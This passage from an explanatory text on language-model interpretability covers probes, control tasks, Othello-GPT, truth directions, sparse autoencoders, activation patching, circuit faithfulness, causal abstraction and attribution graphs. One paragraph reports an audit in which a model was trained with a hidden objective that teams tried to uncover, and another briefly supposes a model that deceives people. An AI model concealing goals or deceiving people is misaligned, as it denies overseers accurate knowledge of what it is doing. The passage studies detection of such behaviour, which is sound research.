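Harding would test for use by changing the activations so that classifiers become less certain about the property, and checking whether the output gets worse in a way that fits the property. For example, a model might continue "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If we remove the information that the subject is singular, the two words should become about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, we have disturbed something else. In the mango sentence, removing information about the giver should bring the probabilities of "Juana" and "Kristi" closer together. A shift from both names to "them" would not count as support.

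The change must also leave other information alone, because the same activations can carry information about several properties. Harding checks this with classifiers for the other properties, whose outputs should stay nearly the same. For the giver explanation, the most important other property is which name occurs twice, so the check needs sentences in which the giver is not the repeated name. Since nobody can check every property, Harding suggests checking those that appear in plausible rival explanations, and comparing the effects with those of random changes of the same size.

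Harding illustrates the third criterion with BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher thinks it treated "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, changing the internal state to mark "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. We can test the giver explanation the same way on a text such as "Kristi, after a word with Juana, gave it to". A network that picks the nearest name before "gave" might mark Juana as the giver and answer "Kristi". Correcting the mark should then raise the score of "Juana". If the network has no state for givers, there is nothing to correct, and we need another explanation for the error.

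### Does representation depend on the task?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts versions of the first two criteria but objects to tying them to a single task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how she gets between any other two points in the city. If we say only that she represents the city for the first journey, we lose most of what the map explains. Yetman's own conditions instead cover all the tasks where the property matters, and they refer to robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.

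Harding's narrower claim is enough to explain one output, and Yetman doesn't consider its narrowness a serious fault given her aims. The objection matters when someone uses the explanation to predict other behaviour. Suppose a state marks Kristi as the giver when the model has to name the receiver, but plays no part when the model answers "Who gave the mango away?" It would then be misleading to say without qualification that the model represents givers.

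Yetman also rejects Harding's third criterion, that accurate representations should explain success and inaccurate ones should explain failure. Someone with a perfect map will reliably get lost if she holds it upside down, and someone whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do fine if she only uses highways. Yetman concludes that the criteria for recognising representations don't need to include misrepresentation.

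These examples show that we can't infer an inaccurate representation from a failure, or an accurate one from a success. But the second example works only because a map can be wrong, which is all the criterion requires. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, includes the possibility of error among the core marks of the kind of representation that theories of cognition try to explain. Information in the strict sense doesn't allow for error. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes, on the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. The criterion is therefore worth keeping as a question about what the state would be wrong about, not as a theory of why models fail.

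### Weaker and stronger senses of the word

Researchers often disagree about whether a network "represents" something because they use the word differently. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sort these uses into three levels:

| Level | What it requires | What would meet it for "giver" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | The state depends statistically on the property | Some classifier, however complicated, can identify the giver |
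| 2. Usable | The information is relevant to the system's goals, in a format it could use, or both | A simple classifier can identify the giver, and the giver matters to the next word |
| 3. Used | The state affects what the system does | Changing the state changes the answer |

Information can be useful without being in a convenient format, and vice versa. The signals that leave the eye carry useful information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process it heavily before a simple readout would work. A rat's brain may encode the texture of a maze's walls in a convenient format even though the texture doesn't help the rat find food.

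Baker and colleagues think different research projects need different notions of representation, so they don't regard the higher levels as more correct. Level 1 is suitable for comparing the mathematical properties of two layers, but attributing a motivating reason to a model requires Level 3. At Level 1, one's heart rate represents one's excitement, and there is no basis for saying that a state has the wrong content. Level 1 also doesn't determine which of several things a state represents. Certain cells in the visual system respond to a bright patch next to a dark one, and at Level 1 they represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, all at the same time. Similarly, a state that responds to "Kristi" in the mango sentence could represent the giver, the repeated name and the name before "gave".

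### Training a probe

The usual way to look for information is to train a probe. To look for the giver in GPT-2 small, an experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Write several thousand sentences with different names, verbs and word orders, and label each one according to whether the first-named or the second-named friend is the giver.
2. Run the network on every sentence and record its activations at a chosen place, such as the output of layer 8 at the last word.
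3. Set aside a fifth of the sentences and train the probe on the rest. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations for each label and turns the sums into probabilities. Only the probe's weights change, not the network's.
4. Measure how often the probe is right on the sentences it was not trained on. Guessing would be right half the time.

The last step matters because a probe can memorise its training examples. *Conditional probing* (2021) includes separate training and test data in its formal definition of a probing experiment. But separate data isn't enough if the same shortcut works on both sets. A probe trained and tested only on standard mango sentences could learn to output the repeated name and be right every time. The test set should therefore include new names and sentences like the one about Rosa.

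A probe also mustn't be too powerful. A large probe may identify the giver from information about words and positions, even if the rest of the network could never do so. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt. If I get stuck on the clues, it doesn't help me that someone cleverer could follow them, but if a child can follow them, I should be able to as well. Harding therefore prefers linear probes and, within each type of probe, the smallest one that performs as well as the larger ones.

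Another precaution, used in *Conditional probing*, is to compare the layer with a baseline. The experimenter trains one probe on the baseline alone, such as the network's initial codes for the words, and another on the baseline together with the layer. If the second probe does no better, the layer has added nothing that this type of probe can use. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021) presents software for running many such checks together and warns that probing without them can lead to premature or incorrect claims.

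### Control tasks

A probe's accuracy, even if it is 95%, is hard to interpret without knowing how much the probe could have memorised. To measure this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) introduced control tasks, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For example, "mango" might always get 1 and "bar" always 0. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its label.

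Suppose that we probe for whether a word is a noun, and that guessing would be right half the time on both tasks:

| Probe | Accuracy on nouns | Accuracy on random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Small | 95% | 55% | 40 points |

The large probe's result shows little, because a probe that can learn random labels for 90% of words could have memorised which words are nouns. The small probe can hardly memorise anything, so its 95% accuracy is much better evidence that nouns are easy to pick out from the activations. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random ones.

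The words in the random-label test must also occur in the training data, since a probe can't predict a random label for a new word. For the giver, one could assign a random label to each ordered pair of names and test the probe on new sentences with the same pairs.

Even high selectivity doesn't show whether the network uses a feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates the claim that a feature has become linearly decodable from the claim that later computation uses it, and adds that a probe alone can't establish the second. For example, a network might clearly encode which words are nouns without ever using that information.

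### A board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known experiments of this kind use a small language model trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs flips them to her own colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained the model, Othello-GPT, on millions of games written as lists of moves, such as "A4, E6, B3", without giving it the rules or a description of the board. When it continued a game, up to 99.99% of its moves were legal.

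The model might have memorised sequences of moves. To test this, Li and colleagues removed a quarter of the possible lines of play from the training games and trained a version on the rest. On ordinary games, 99.98% of its moves were still legal. This makes pure memorisation implausible, but it doesn't show that the model keeps track of a board. Yetman makes the general point with the example of Maha, who drives to pick up her children from school by a route she has never taken. She may have used a map, but she could also have tried every possible road.

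Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with an extra, non-linear layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network's activations.

To see whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, then let the later layers run on the new values. They compared the moves the model favoured with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, they found an average of 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, for which the model can't have memorised moves.

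Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that linear probes could recover the model's board, which had seemed to be encoded in a complicated, non-linear way. The probes succeeded if they labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. The researchers also switched discs on the model's board from "yours" to "mine" or back by adding a vector to its activations, and the predicted moves changed to fit.

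The two results are compatible. Suppose the network has one direction for "this disc is mine" and another for "it is black's turn". The disc is black if both are true or if neither is. No weighted sum of the two can pick out those cases, for the same reason that a single unit can't approve loans only when exactly one applicant has a job. A non-linear probe can, but only by doing part of the computation itself. Li and colleagues had shown that the information was there and that it mattered, but a different set of labels fitted the network's states more simply.

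An explanation of one of the model's moves should therefore say that a disc belonged to the opponent, not that it was white. Late in the game, even that explanation may be false. Yetman reports that Nanda and colleagues found the model often computed its next move before it had computed the state of the board, probably because nearly every empty square is a legal move by then. A probe would still find the board state in a later layer, but that representation could not have been the reason for the move.

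Othello is also an unusually favourable case, because experimenters know the true state of the board after every move and can list the legal moves that follow from it. Neither is true of most things a person might say a chat model had in mind.

### What would count as a belief

Some explanations attribute a belief to a model, such as "It recommended the umbrella because it believed that umbrellas keep people dry". Such an explanation is correct only if the model has a state that marks "umbrellas keep people dry" as true, as well as states for umbrellas and dryness. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four standards for a state that marks a statement as true, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

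The supposed beliefs we read off the model's state should mostly be true on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Otherwise they can't help explain why the model does well. But researchers can test accuracy only on statements whose truth is settled. Among these, being true nearly coincides with being easy to verify online and with being believed by most Westerners, so a probe that detects either of those properties instead of truth could pass the test.

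**Coherence.** If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" as for "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should also mark combinations of sentences consistently. We can apply this standard without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't mark both "even" and "odd" as true. However, many things besides belief are coherent. For example, what is true in a work of fiction can be just as consistent as what is actually true.

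**Uniformity** requires that the same way of reading the state work for cities, numbers and people. This is a practical requirement, because without it we couldn't use a probe on subjects where we don't already know what the model believes. A model might track the truth differently for each subject, and then it would have beliefs in some sense, but no single state for us to read. Uniformity doesn't identify belief either, since a direction that represents "people often say this" might also work across subjects.

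**Use.** The model should rely on the state as one relies on a belief. If we flip the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, a model that recommended an umbrella for the rain might recommend a newspaper instead. This is harder to test than the board state in Othello-GPT, because what a model does with a belief depends on its aims. Even a model that tries to deceive people does better with true beliefs than with false ones. An easier test is to ask the model whether a statement is true, flip the supposed truth state and see whether the answer flips. But a state that controls only whether the model writes "True" or "False" would also pass that test.

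Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion corresponds to Harding's information criterion, and the two use criteria are similar. Herrmann and Levinstein don't need a separate criterion for misrepresentation, because a state that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly.

### Why truth probes failed on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier tested probes that other researchers trained to separate true statements from false ones. The original training data contained sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but none with "not". When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from more than 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. A method based on coherence was also fragile.

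If the probes had ignored the word "not", they would have been right on only about 20% of the negated sentences, so a result near 50% suggests a different explanation. Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler (2024) proposed that language models have one direction for truth in general and another whose meaning reverses when the sentence contains a negation. We can write *t* = 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* = 1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for a negated one. A probe trained only on ordinary sentences can't tell the two directions apart, so it might learn their sum, *t* + *pt*. This equals 2*t* for ordinary sentences, which separates true from false perfectly, but *t* − *t* = 0 for negated ones, so the probe can only guess.

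Training on both kinds of sentence solves this problem. Other shortcuts are harder to remove, because researchers have to think of them first. Hadas Orgad and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect when a model's answers were wrong, and found that the probes often failed on kinds of question they hadn't been trained on. They took this to mean that models have several skill-specific ways of encoding truthfulness rather than a universal one.

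*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* suggests that such claims should specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset, because whether a feature has a linear code can depend on each of them. For example, a report could state that "in this model, a direction at layer 15 separates true from false statements about cities, with and without negation" instead of "the model has a truth direction", which omits most of these details. Readers can then see that the result doesn't cover medical advice.

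Probes are also limited to finding what is active at the time, because they read activations. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active, from dispositional ones, which a network would store in its weights. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when she is asleep. To test a model for the same belief, the experimenter has to present a sentence about Paris, and the model may form its judgement only then.

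### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

An experimenter who trains a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder finds directions first and leaves their meaning for later. It is a small network that learns to reproduce another network's activations from a short list of active features. In GPT-2 small an activation vector *h* has 768 numbers, and an autoencoder might have 25,000 units, of which only a few dozen are active at once. It calculates

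*f* = ReLU(*Ah* + *a*) and *ĥ* = *Bf* + *b*,

where *f* lists the activations of its units, *ĥ* is its reconstruction of *h*, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training adjusts *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* to make

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises having many active units. A larger *λ* leads to fewer active units and a less exact reconstruction. Each column of *B* is a direction in the original network's activations, and researchers call it a feature.

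Typically, a language model reads the passages where the feature was most active and writes a short label for it. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) developed a way to score such labels for single neurons, and others later applied it to features. A second language model receives only the label and some new text, and estimates how active the neuron will be at each word. The score measures how closely these estimates match the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match. Of the 307,200 neurons they labelled in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, only a little over 1,000 had labels that scored 0.8 or more.

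A method that takes less compute is to ask the second model to pick which passages activate the feature. The result depends heavily on which passages are in the test. Suppose a feature is labelled "the person who gives something", and it responds to a giver in 95 of 100 passages where it is active. The label looks good, but if the feature is active in only 30 of 100 passages that contain a giver, it responds to something narrower, perhaps names just before "gave". To find this out, the test must include near misses, such as "The mango came from Kristi" and "Kristi showed it to". Jing Huang and colleagues (2023) found high error rates even among the labels that Bills and colleagues had been most confident about.

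Interventions provide further evidence of what a model represents. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed its activation at ten times its original value, the model brought up the bridge where it otherwise would not, and said it was the bridge. After a similar change to a feature for brain science, the model answered "neuroscience" instead of "physics" when asked for the most interesting science. Yetman thinks these features appear to meet all four conditions in *Representation in large language models*. That judgment seems generous, because such high activations may never occur in normal use, and the experiments don't show what the features contribute at ordinary levels.

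Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results on practical tasks. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, and the team without access to the model's internals failed. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built from autoencoder features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests, and decided to give this research lower priority. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage for autoencoders. So a simple probe is usually the better choice when we already know which property we want to find, while autoencoders are more useful when we don't know what to look for.

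Barez and colleagues list several ways in which autoencoders fail. Some units are never active, and others duplicate each other. A feature for names may split into separate features for women's names and men's names when the autoencoder is larger. A general feature may also have gaps because a more specific one has absorbed part of its role, so that a feature for givers is silent whenever the giver is Kristi. Training again from a different random start can produce different features. For these reasons, the lack of a feature labelled "giver" is weak evidence that the network has no state for givers. (Finding one may not mean much either, because autoencoders can also produce plausible features from networks with random weights.)

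### When a search finds nothing

A failed search shows only that the property was not there in the form the experimenter looked for. If research on Othello-GPT had stopped with the linear probes for black and white, which were a reasonable search, people might have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent the board. A search can also fail because the information is in another layer or at another word.

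Yetman considers one probe's failure poor evidence that the system lacks a representation, but the failure of every probe tried strong, though not conclusive, evidence. This evidence is stronger when the probes are more varied. Ten linear probes on the same layer all test for the same kind of encoding, so the last nine add little. A linear probe, a small non-linear probe and an autoencoder, each applied to several layers, test for more of the ways the system could encode the information.

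It also helps to know whether the search would have found the property if it were there. An experimenter can try the same method on a compiled network known to represent givers, or on a similar property that GPT-2 small certainly represents. If the probes fail there too, their original failure in GPT-2 small is weak evidence that the property is absent. If they succeed nearly every time, the evidence is stronger, but a trained network may still use a code that the compiled one doesn't.

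A careful report of a failed search would therefore read something like "No linear probe at the last word, in any of the 12 layers, identified the giver more often than chance once we separated givers from repeated names". Someone who still prefers the giver explanation should then say what other form the state might take and how to look for it. The failed search doesn't establish that GPT-2 small cannot represent givers, which would take a proof about its architecture or a full account of its weights.

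## Testing whether the represented reason produced the output

Even if a probe finds the giver in GPT-2 small's activations, the network might answer "Juana" only because "Kristi" occurs twice. Researchers intervene on the state that marks the giver to find out whether the answer depended on it.

### Removing information

An ablation removes a part of the network, or the information in it, and measures how much the output changes. The later layers still need an input, so the experimenter has to put something in the part's place. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compare four common choices:

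- zeros
- activations from a run with random noise added to the input
- the part's average activation over a set of other sentences, as in the knockouts of GPT-2 small's heads
- the part's activation on one other sentence, which researchers call resampling.

Replacing activations with averages or resampled values keeps the network closer to its usual states than zeros do, but leaves some information in place. If every sentence in the set continues with a name, the average activation still indicates that a name comes next. Ablating with averages therefore tests how the network chooses between names, while ablating with zeros may also disrupt whatever makes it produce a name at all.

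### Copying a state from another sentence

Activation patching uses a resampled value, but the experimenter picks the other sentence for a purpose. For example:

1. Run the network on a source sentence, "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Juana gave it to", and store the activation of one attention head at the last word.
2. Run the network on the base sentence, in which Kristi gives the mango, with the stored activation in place of that head's own.
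3. Compare the logits of "Juana" and "Kristi" with those from an ordinary run on the base sentence.

If the logit for "Juana" is normally 3.5 higher than the logit for "Kristi" and the patch reduces this difference to 1.75, the reduction is 50%. A reduction of more than 100% means that "Kristi" now has the higher logit. Counting how often the answer flips instead would miss partial effects. Patching any one of three heads might remove half of the difference and never flip the answer, although patching all three would.

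The direction of copying also determines what is tested. Copying an activation from a sentence with three different names into a mango sentence tests whether the network needs that head's information. Copying from a mango sentence into the three-name sentence tests whether the information is enough to restore the preference. If two heads carry the same information and either is sufficient, neither may appear to matter in the first test, while the second will identify both.

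The source sentence can't distinguish between our two explanations, because it changes the giver and the repeated name together. A better source would be "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Juana laughed. Rosa gave it to", where Juana's name is repeated but Rosa is the giver. If the copied state marks the repeated name, the network should suppress "Juana" and answer "Kristi". If it marks the giver, the network should suppress neither friend's name, and the two logits should move closer together.

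### Causal scrubbing

Patching tests one or a few parts at a time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a test for a whole hypothesis about a network. The idea is that any such hypothesis implies which activations one could swap without affecting the behaviour.

Suppose we hypothesize that one head carries only the information that the second-named friend's name occurs twice, and that another head is irrelevant. We can then replace the first head's activation with its activation on any sentence with the same pattern, such as "Friends Omar and Lena bought a lamp at the market. Lena gave it to". We can replace the second head's activation with its activation on any sentence at all. We make all these replacements at once, using randomly chosen sentences, and repeat this many times. If the first head also carried the name "Kristi", the replacement would change it to "Lena", and the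 network's preference for "Juana" might shrink.

A common score is the share of the network's performance that remains after the exchanges. Suppose the average loss is 0.2 for the original network, 1.0 for a baseline without the relevant information, and 0.4 after the exchanges. The score is then (1.0 − 0.4) / (1.0 − 0.2), or 75%.

A vague hypothesis can easily score well. If the hypothesis is only that every activation matters, the experimenter can't exchange any of them, so the network behaves exactly as before. A good score is stronger evidence when the hypothesis allows more exchanges. Redwood Research applied the test to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a network that checks whether brackets balance. In larger networks the full test is often impractical because it treats every path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues point out that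 the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### The circuit behind "Juana"

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by starting at the output of GPT-2 small and working backwards. They used path patching, which changes what one attention head contributes to certain later parts of the model but leaves its other effects unchanged. This can show whether a head affects the logits directly or only by influencing another head.

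Three heads in layers 9 and 10 directly raised the logit of the right name the most. An attention head assigns weights that add up to 1 across the words in the text, and these three gave the receiver's name an average weight of 0.59. They also copy what they attend to. When Wang and colleagues simulated each head attending only to one name, that name was among its five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

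Four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer these copying heads away from the giver's name. They attend mainly to the second "Kristi" and pass on both the name and the position of its first occurrence. The position has the greater effect. It comes from earlier heads that attend from the second "Kristi" to the first, or to the word just after it. When Wang and colleagues patched in altered positions from these earlier heads, the preference for the right name fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the steering heads. Patching in different names at the same positions had less than 8% of that effect.

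Knocking out all three copying heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because eight other heads, some of which normally do something else, took over the copying. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a part does nothing in the intact network.

Because of such backups, Wang and colleagues measured more than whether the circuit could do the task. Let *F*(*M*) be the average logit difference for the full network *M*, and *F*(*C*) the average when only the circuit *C* works normally and they have replaced everything else with averages. They used three criteria:

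| Criterion | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: the circuit does the task about as well as the network | The gap between *F*(*M*) and *F*(*C*) | 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% |
| Completeness: the two stay alike when both lose the same heads | The gap between *F*(*M* without *K*) and *F*(*C* without *K*), for many sets of heads *K* | Small for random sets, but up to 3.09 for the worst sets they found |
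| Minimality: every head in the circuit contributes | The change in the circuit's score when it loses one more head, after a suitable set *K* is already gone | At least 1% of the original difference for every head |

Completeness is a harder test than faithfulness. If a network has two identical mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the answer, an explanation that describes only one of them is perfectly faithful by the measure in the table. But if we switch off that mechanism in both the explanation and the network, the network still answers correctly, while the explanation has no mechanism left to produce the answer. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and some heads that work against the right answer. Its gap in the faithfulness test was only 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46, but it was clearly less complete.

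The circuit supports the repetition explanation. Its main signal is the position of an earlier occurrence of the same name, which does not depend on who gives what. Wang and colleagues checked this with texts like the one in which Juana laughs before Kristi gives the mango away. If the network relied on who the giver was, Juana's laughing should make little difference, but the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the network scored the giver's name higher in 23% of cases instead of 0.7%. An extra sentence about the giver instead lowered that share to 0.4%, so the added sentence alone was not the cause.

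Still, "The model suppresses the name that occurs twice" is an incomplete explanation. In the longer texts both names occur twice, but the network usually ranked the right one higher. The steering heads' other signal, the name before "gave", may help. Wang and colleagues also did not work out what the MLP steps contribute, though the network could not do the task when they knocked out all of these steps after the first layer. A more accurate explanation would be "It detected that the second friend's name had appeared before, and mainly because of that it copied the first friend's name".

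### Scores that depend on the ablation

The 87% figure depends on how Wang and colleagues ran the test. Miller and colleagues list six choices an experimenter must make, such as which parts to ablate and what to replace them with. They found that no two of seven earlier studies of networks made the same combination of choices.

They then tested the mango circuit in other ways. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, although their circuit is a claim about connections between heads. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores. With the word positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, so the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the network did. This is worrying because this version of the test best fits the original claim. Replacing averages with resampled activations lowered the scores, and so did ablating at every word position.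 Some combinations scored below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

The score even depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the network's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second would have given them a substantially higher score. The average also hides large differences between sentences, a few of which have scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit whose logit difference is much too large on some sentences and much too small on others can match the network on average without explaining most of the network's answers.

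Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation is part of what defines the task. In Lindner and colleagues' compiled "x" counter, one connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every text. Resampling leaves this information intact and makes the connection seem unnecessary, while replacing it with zeros destroys the information and makes the connection seem essential. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the right circuit and to search for it, three automatic search methods all found it perfectly.

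The circuit a researcher finds also depends partly on the sentences used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched automatically for GPT-2's circuit on several forms of this task. In one comparison, a circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. To help decide when a score is good enough, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* presents statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether any part of the circuit is unnecessary. It applies these tests to six published circuits.

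Anyone who claims that a circuit is "87% faithful" should therefore describe the sentences used, the parts ablated, the values that replaced them and the method of averaging. The evidence for repetition in the mango case depends less on these choices than the 87% figure does, because some of it comes from the longer texts, which involve no ablation.

### Swapping the values of an algorithm

A circuit identifies which parts of a network matter, but an explanation also specifies what those parts represent. Causal abstraction makes claims about what they represent testable by defining a precise relation between the network and a simpler algorithm, in which matching interventions have matching effects. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues propose it in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability in general.

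To match the interventions we need an alignment map, the function *τ* that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input *x* and every intervention *i* that *τ* can translate,

*τ*(network's result on *x* after *i*) = algorithm's result on *τ*(*x*) after *τ*(*i*).

We get the same result whether we change the network and then translate, or translate first and then make the matching change in the algorithm.

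Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, tested this on a network that receives four objects and should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does, or (*x*₁ = *x*₂) = (*x*₃ = *x*₄). A natural algorithm checks whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the two results.

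An interchange intervention is activation patching with a prediction from the algorithm. We run the network on a base input, such as A A B C, but give its "left pair" state the value that it has on a source input, such as D E F F:

| | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A A B C | True | False | False |
| Source: D E F F | False | True | False |
| Base with the left value from the source | False | False | True |

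The answer is "false" for both original inputs, but the algorithm predicts "true" after the swap, so the network can't pass by repeating either original answer.

We can follow the swap through the neurons of a small network. Its left two neurons, from the earlier example, compute *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁ and output 0 if the result is negative. Its right two do the same for *x*₃ and *x*₄. The network answers "true" if both pairs add up to 0 or neither does. On the base input 1 1 2 3, the left neurons hold 0 and 0 and the right neurons hold 0 and 1. On the source input 4 5 6 6, the left neurons hold 0 and 1. After we copy these two values into the base run, each pair adds up to 1, and the network answers "true", as predicted.

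Suppose we wrongly thought the first neuron alone represented the left pair. Copying its value, 0, would change nothing, so the network would still output "false". With the source 5 4 6 6, the same mistake would go unnoticed because the first neuron would hold 1. We therefore need many swaps. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. If the outputs match in 92 of 100 swaps, IIA is 0.92. For a task with two equally common answers, guessing would give about 0.5, so an IIA of 0.6 is only slightly better than guessing.

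IIA also depends on which inputs we use. An algorithm that uses the giver and one that uses the repeated name would get the same score if we tested only standard mango sentences.

### Finding where a variable lies

Researchers who use this approach first choose an algorithm, then look for its variables in the network, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls what-then-where. At first they compared variables with groups of whole neurons, but this comparison fails if the network spreads a variable over several neurons.

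Geiger and colleagues give a small example, which we can describe as a network that approves a joint loan only if both applicants have jobs. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be 1 for a job and 0 for none. The network has two neurons,

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂,

and approves the loan if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8. It always gives the right answer. Suppose that only the second applicant has a job, so *h*₁ is −0.34 and *h*₂ is 0.94. If *h*₁ stood for the first applicant's job, copying it from a case where both have jobs should lead to approval. But *h*₁ is 0.60 in that case, and 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54, so the network still refuses.

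The variable is spread across two neurons. The sum 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ equals *x*₁, apart from rounding, and 0.94*h*₂ − 0.34*h*₁ equals *x*₂. These sums give the same activations along axes rotated by 20 degrees. If we swap the value along the first new axis and then rotate back to the original axes, the network approves the loan.

Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions each variable of the algorithm may occupy.
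2. Begin with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, rotate both sets of activations, swap the chosen dimensions, rotate back and let the later layers run.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the rotation to bring them closer. The network's own weights stay as they are.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs, then measure IIA, preferably on pairs that played no part in the search.

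On the task with four objects, the method found directions in the network's first layer with an IIA of 1.00 for both variables. The best alignment from a search through groups of whole neurons scored only 0.60. In the third layer, IIA was close to 0.5 for every method, possibly because the network had already combined the two comparisons by then. Each score is the best of three attempts, measured on the inputs used for the search. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes the need to guess the number of dimensions by learning it as well.

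A second experiment used BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". Geiger and colleagues found a state with an IIA of 1.00 for the variable "the first word implies the second". But they could split this state almost perfectly into one part that held the first word and another that held the second, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT had apparently stored the two words separately and computed their relation later, so the score of 1.00 was not enough to show that the state represented a taxi as a kind of car. In the network with four objects, a similar attempt to find the first object within the "left pair" state scored about 0.5, so that state did seem to represent whether the pair matched.

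The BERT result shows that even a perfect IIA can lead to the wrong description of a state. A separate problem is whether it can also support the wrong algorithm.

### Attribution graphs

Alignment search requires a starting hypothesis, which we often don't have for a chat model. In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. These diagrams show how features contributed to one output, and researchers can read them first and test them afterwards.

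The first step is to train a replacement model, in which a large set of sparsely active features from a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP steps. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLP outputs instead of reproducing the activations it reads. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

For an 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. To explain a particular output, the researchers therefore add error terms, which supply what the features miss. If the original MLP step contributes 10 in some direction and the features contribute 7, the error term contributes the other 3. The researchers also copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. The replacement then gives exactly the original's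 output on that prompt, and the effect of one feature on another is simple to calculate. For example, a feature with activation 2 and a connection of strength 3 adds 6 to the next feature's input. Finally, the researchers remove the least influential features to make the diagram small enough to read.

Because the error terms guarantee an exact match, the match is not evidence that the features are right. These terms are also unexplained, so if much of the influence on an answer passes through them, the graph leaves out much of how the model reached that answer.

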